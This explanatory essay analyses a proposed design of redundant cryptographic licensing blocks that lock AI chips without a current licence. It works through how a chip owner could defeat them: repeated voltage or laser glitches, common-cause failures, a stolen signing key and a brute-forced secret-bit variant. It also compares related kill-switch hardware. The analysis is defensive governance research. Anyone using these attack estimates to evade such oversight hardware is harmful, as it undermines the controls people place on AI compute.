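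Petrie says in one place that the attacker must defeat a majority of the blocks and in another that the attacker must defeat all of them. The true number depends on the chip's layout. An owner who unlocked only a minority of blocks might be able to rewrite a program to use just the unlocked parts, which could be enough for slower work. To prevent this, Petrie wants every path through the chip to pass through several blocks. If each path passed through three blocks and 1% of blocks had failed independently, about one path in a million would be open.

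However, the faults don't all have to happen at once. A block that accepts a false licence stays unlocked until it uses up its allowance or the chip loses power, so the attacker can repeat the glitch to unlock more blocks. If each glitch has probability p of unlocking a given block, the expected share of unlocked blocks after n glitches is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is also the chance of unlocking a single block within n attempts. With p at 1%, both pass one half at the 69th glitch, so having 10,000 blocks instead of one would add almost no delay.

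The glitch detectors are what prevents this. Suppose that each glitch also has a probability r of resetting a block that is already unlocked. The share of unlocked blocks, u, stops growing when as many blocks lock as unlock, so that p(1 − u) = ru. This gives

u = p / (p + r).

If p is 1% and r is 10%, the attacker never has many more than 9% of the blocks unlocked at once. The detectors only have to reset blocks more often than the glitch unlocks them. Petrie lists the detectors as something designers could add, but they seem essential against a patient owner.

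On the RP2350, detectors at their highest sensitivity caught nearly all glitches on the main power supply but missed laser pulses. Having thousands of blocks helps most against lasers, because a laser reaches only a few blocks at a time. Even at five seconds per block, the time Plin needed for one repeated attack, unlocking 5,001 blocks would take about seven hours, and the attacker would have to start again when the allowances ran out. A fault that flipped a high bit in a block's allowance could make it last much longer, so Petrie suggests keeping several copies of the allowance counter in each block.

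### When the blocks fail together

The weakest assumption in the 1% calculation is that the circuits fail independently. When several parts fail because of the same event, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says they contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in American nuclear power plants. Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, names external events and shared vulnerabilities as remaining causes. On an AI chip, a voltage glitch is an external event, and a flaw in the block's design is a shared vulnerability.

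The beta-factor model is the simplest way to model blocks failing together. It assumes that a fraction β of each block's failures comes from a cause that makes every block fail. If each block has a 1% failure rate, all 10,000 fail together with probability 0.01β. The table assumes one attempt per second.

| β | Chance that one glitch unlocks every block | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes |
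| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 12 days |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 100 million | 3.2 years |

Adding more blocks would not change these waits. Only a smaller β would help, and nobody can measure β until somebody builds the blocks.

There is good reason to expect it to be more than negligible. As with the three guarantee processors and their vote, a shared power supply could carry one glitch to all the blocks, and identical circuits are likely to react to it in similar ways. Random timing should make this less likely, and so should the distance between blocks, because the voltage won't drop by exactly the same amount everywhere.

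Neither helps if the design itself has a flaw, because an input that defeats one block will then defeat all its copies. Formal verification is most useful here, because a proof can rule out logical flaws that every copy would share, and a single proof covers all the copies.

The authoriser's private key is another shared point of failure. Anyone who steals it can unlock every block that accepts its signatures, and the public key in the silicon can't be changed afterwards. Petrie recommends dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

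Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random nonce with a counter in one-time programmable memory, but those blocks might then share the high-voltage source that writes to the memory.

One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain their values. After five years, old licences would have revealed at most half of the secret. Petrie reasons that an attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits, which would take roughly a year at one guess per second.

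This looks too optimistic if the attacker can get a new nonce after each wrong guess, because some nonces select far fewer unknown bits. The attacker either already knows a selected bit or guesses it correctly half the time, so the average chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, which cuts the average wait to about three weeks. A larger secret, with more bits in each licence, would restore the safety margin.

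### A fixed circuit or a programmable processor

A complete proof is much easier for a block than for a guarantee processor. The block's specification is a few lines long: the allowance rises only after a valid signature on the current nonce, it falls with every operation, and the logic works only while the allowance is above zero. The block runs no software and accepts no updates. By Petrie's estimate, it has about a fourteenth as many gates as the Ibex processor that Tollec and colleagues analysed in 42 hours.

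The proof might still take some effort, because checking a signature involves multiplying very large numbers. Moro and colleagues' model checker took 29 hours to check a multiplication of 16-bit numbers, so an automatic tool would probably need help from a proof assistant. The proof would also have to account for faults inside the block. Someone would then have to show that no useful path through the AI chip avoids the blocks, which depends on the whole chip.

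The block's simplicity makes it easy to verify but limits what it can enforce. It checks only whether its part of the chip has a current licence. It can't distinguish training a model from running one, or add up the operations that thousands of chips have contributed to a training run. A guarantee processor could do both, and could be given new rules later. Petrie suggests that future blocks could approve only particular models or keep a log of the chip's work, but each addition would make the circuit larger and the proof harder. The authoriser can refuse to renew a licence for any reason, so it could enforce complicated rules if people checked compliance outside the chip.

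Using thousands of blocks also makes a legitimate chip more likely to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of locking permanently, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a locked block. Owners may also object to sending out the nonces, since stolen secrets are easy to hide in random-looking data. Petrie estimates about 10 kB per renewal, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kB.

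### What engineers have built

No one has reported building or attacking a chip with Petrie's blocks, and Ansari found no working prototype of the design. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) described most proposals for enforcing rules in hardware as still policy ideas rather than designs engineers could build.

Some simpler related designs are further along. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a module that disables or slows a graphics processor when it receives a signed 64-byte message from a trusted monitor. Forzani implemented the circuit for two processor designs and confirmed that it rejects repeated messages. The circuit takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area, which fits Petrie's estimate for one block. But it relies on a secret key stored in the chip, and it acts only when it receives an "off"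 signal, so an owner who blocks the signal can keep using the chip.

*WADJET* (2026) reports a working gate on a programmable chip. Software can reach the accelerator's control registers only through the gate, which requires a sealed packet for each job. The accelerator reads and writes its data directly, so the gate doesn't have to handle all the traffic, whereas a guarantee processor might. The design still relies on one gate, which would be a single target for a glitch.

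Petrie's design would need substantial work from the companies that make AI chips, and NVIDIA, the largest of them, opposes the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects kill switches in the company's processors and calls hard-coded, single-point controls "always a bad idea". The blocks would remove the single point of control from the hardware, but whoever controls the signing keys would still control all the blocks.
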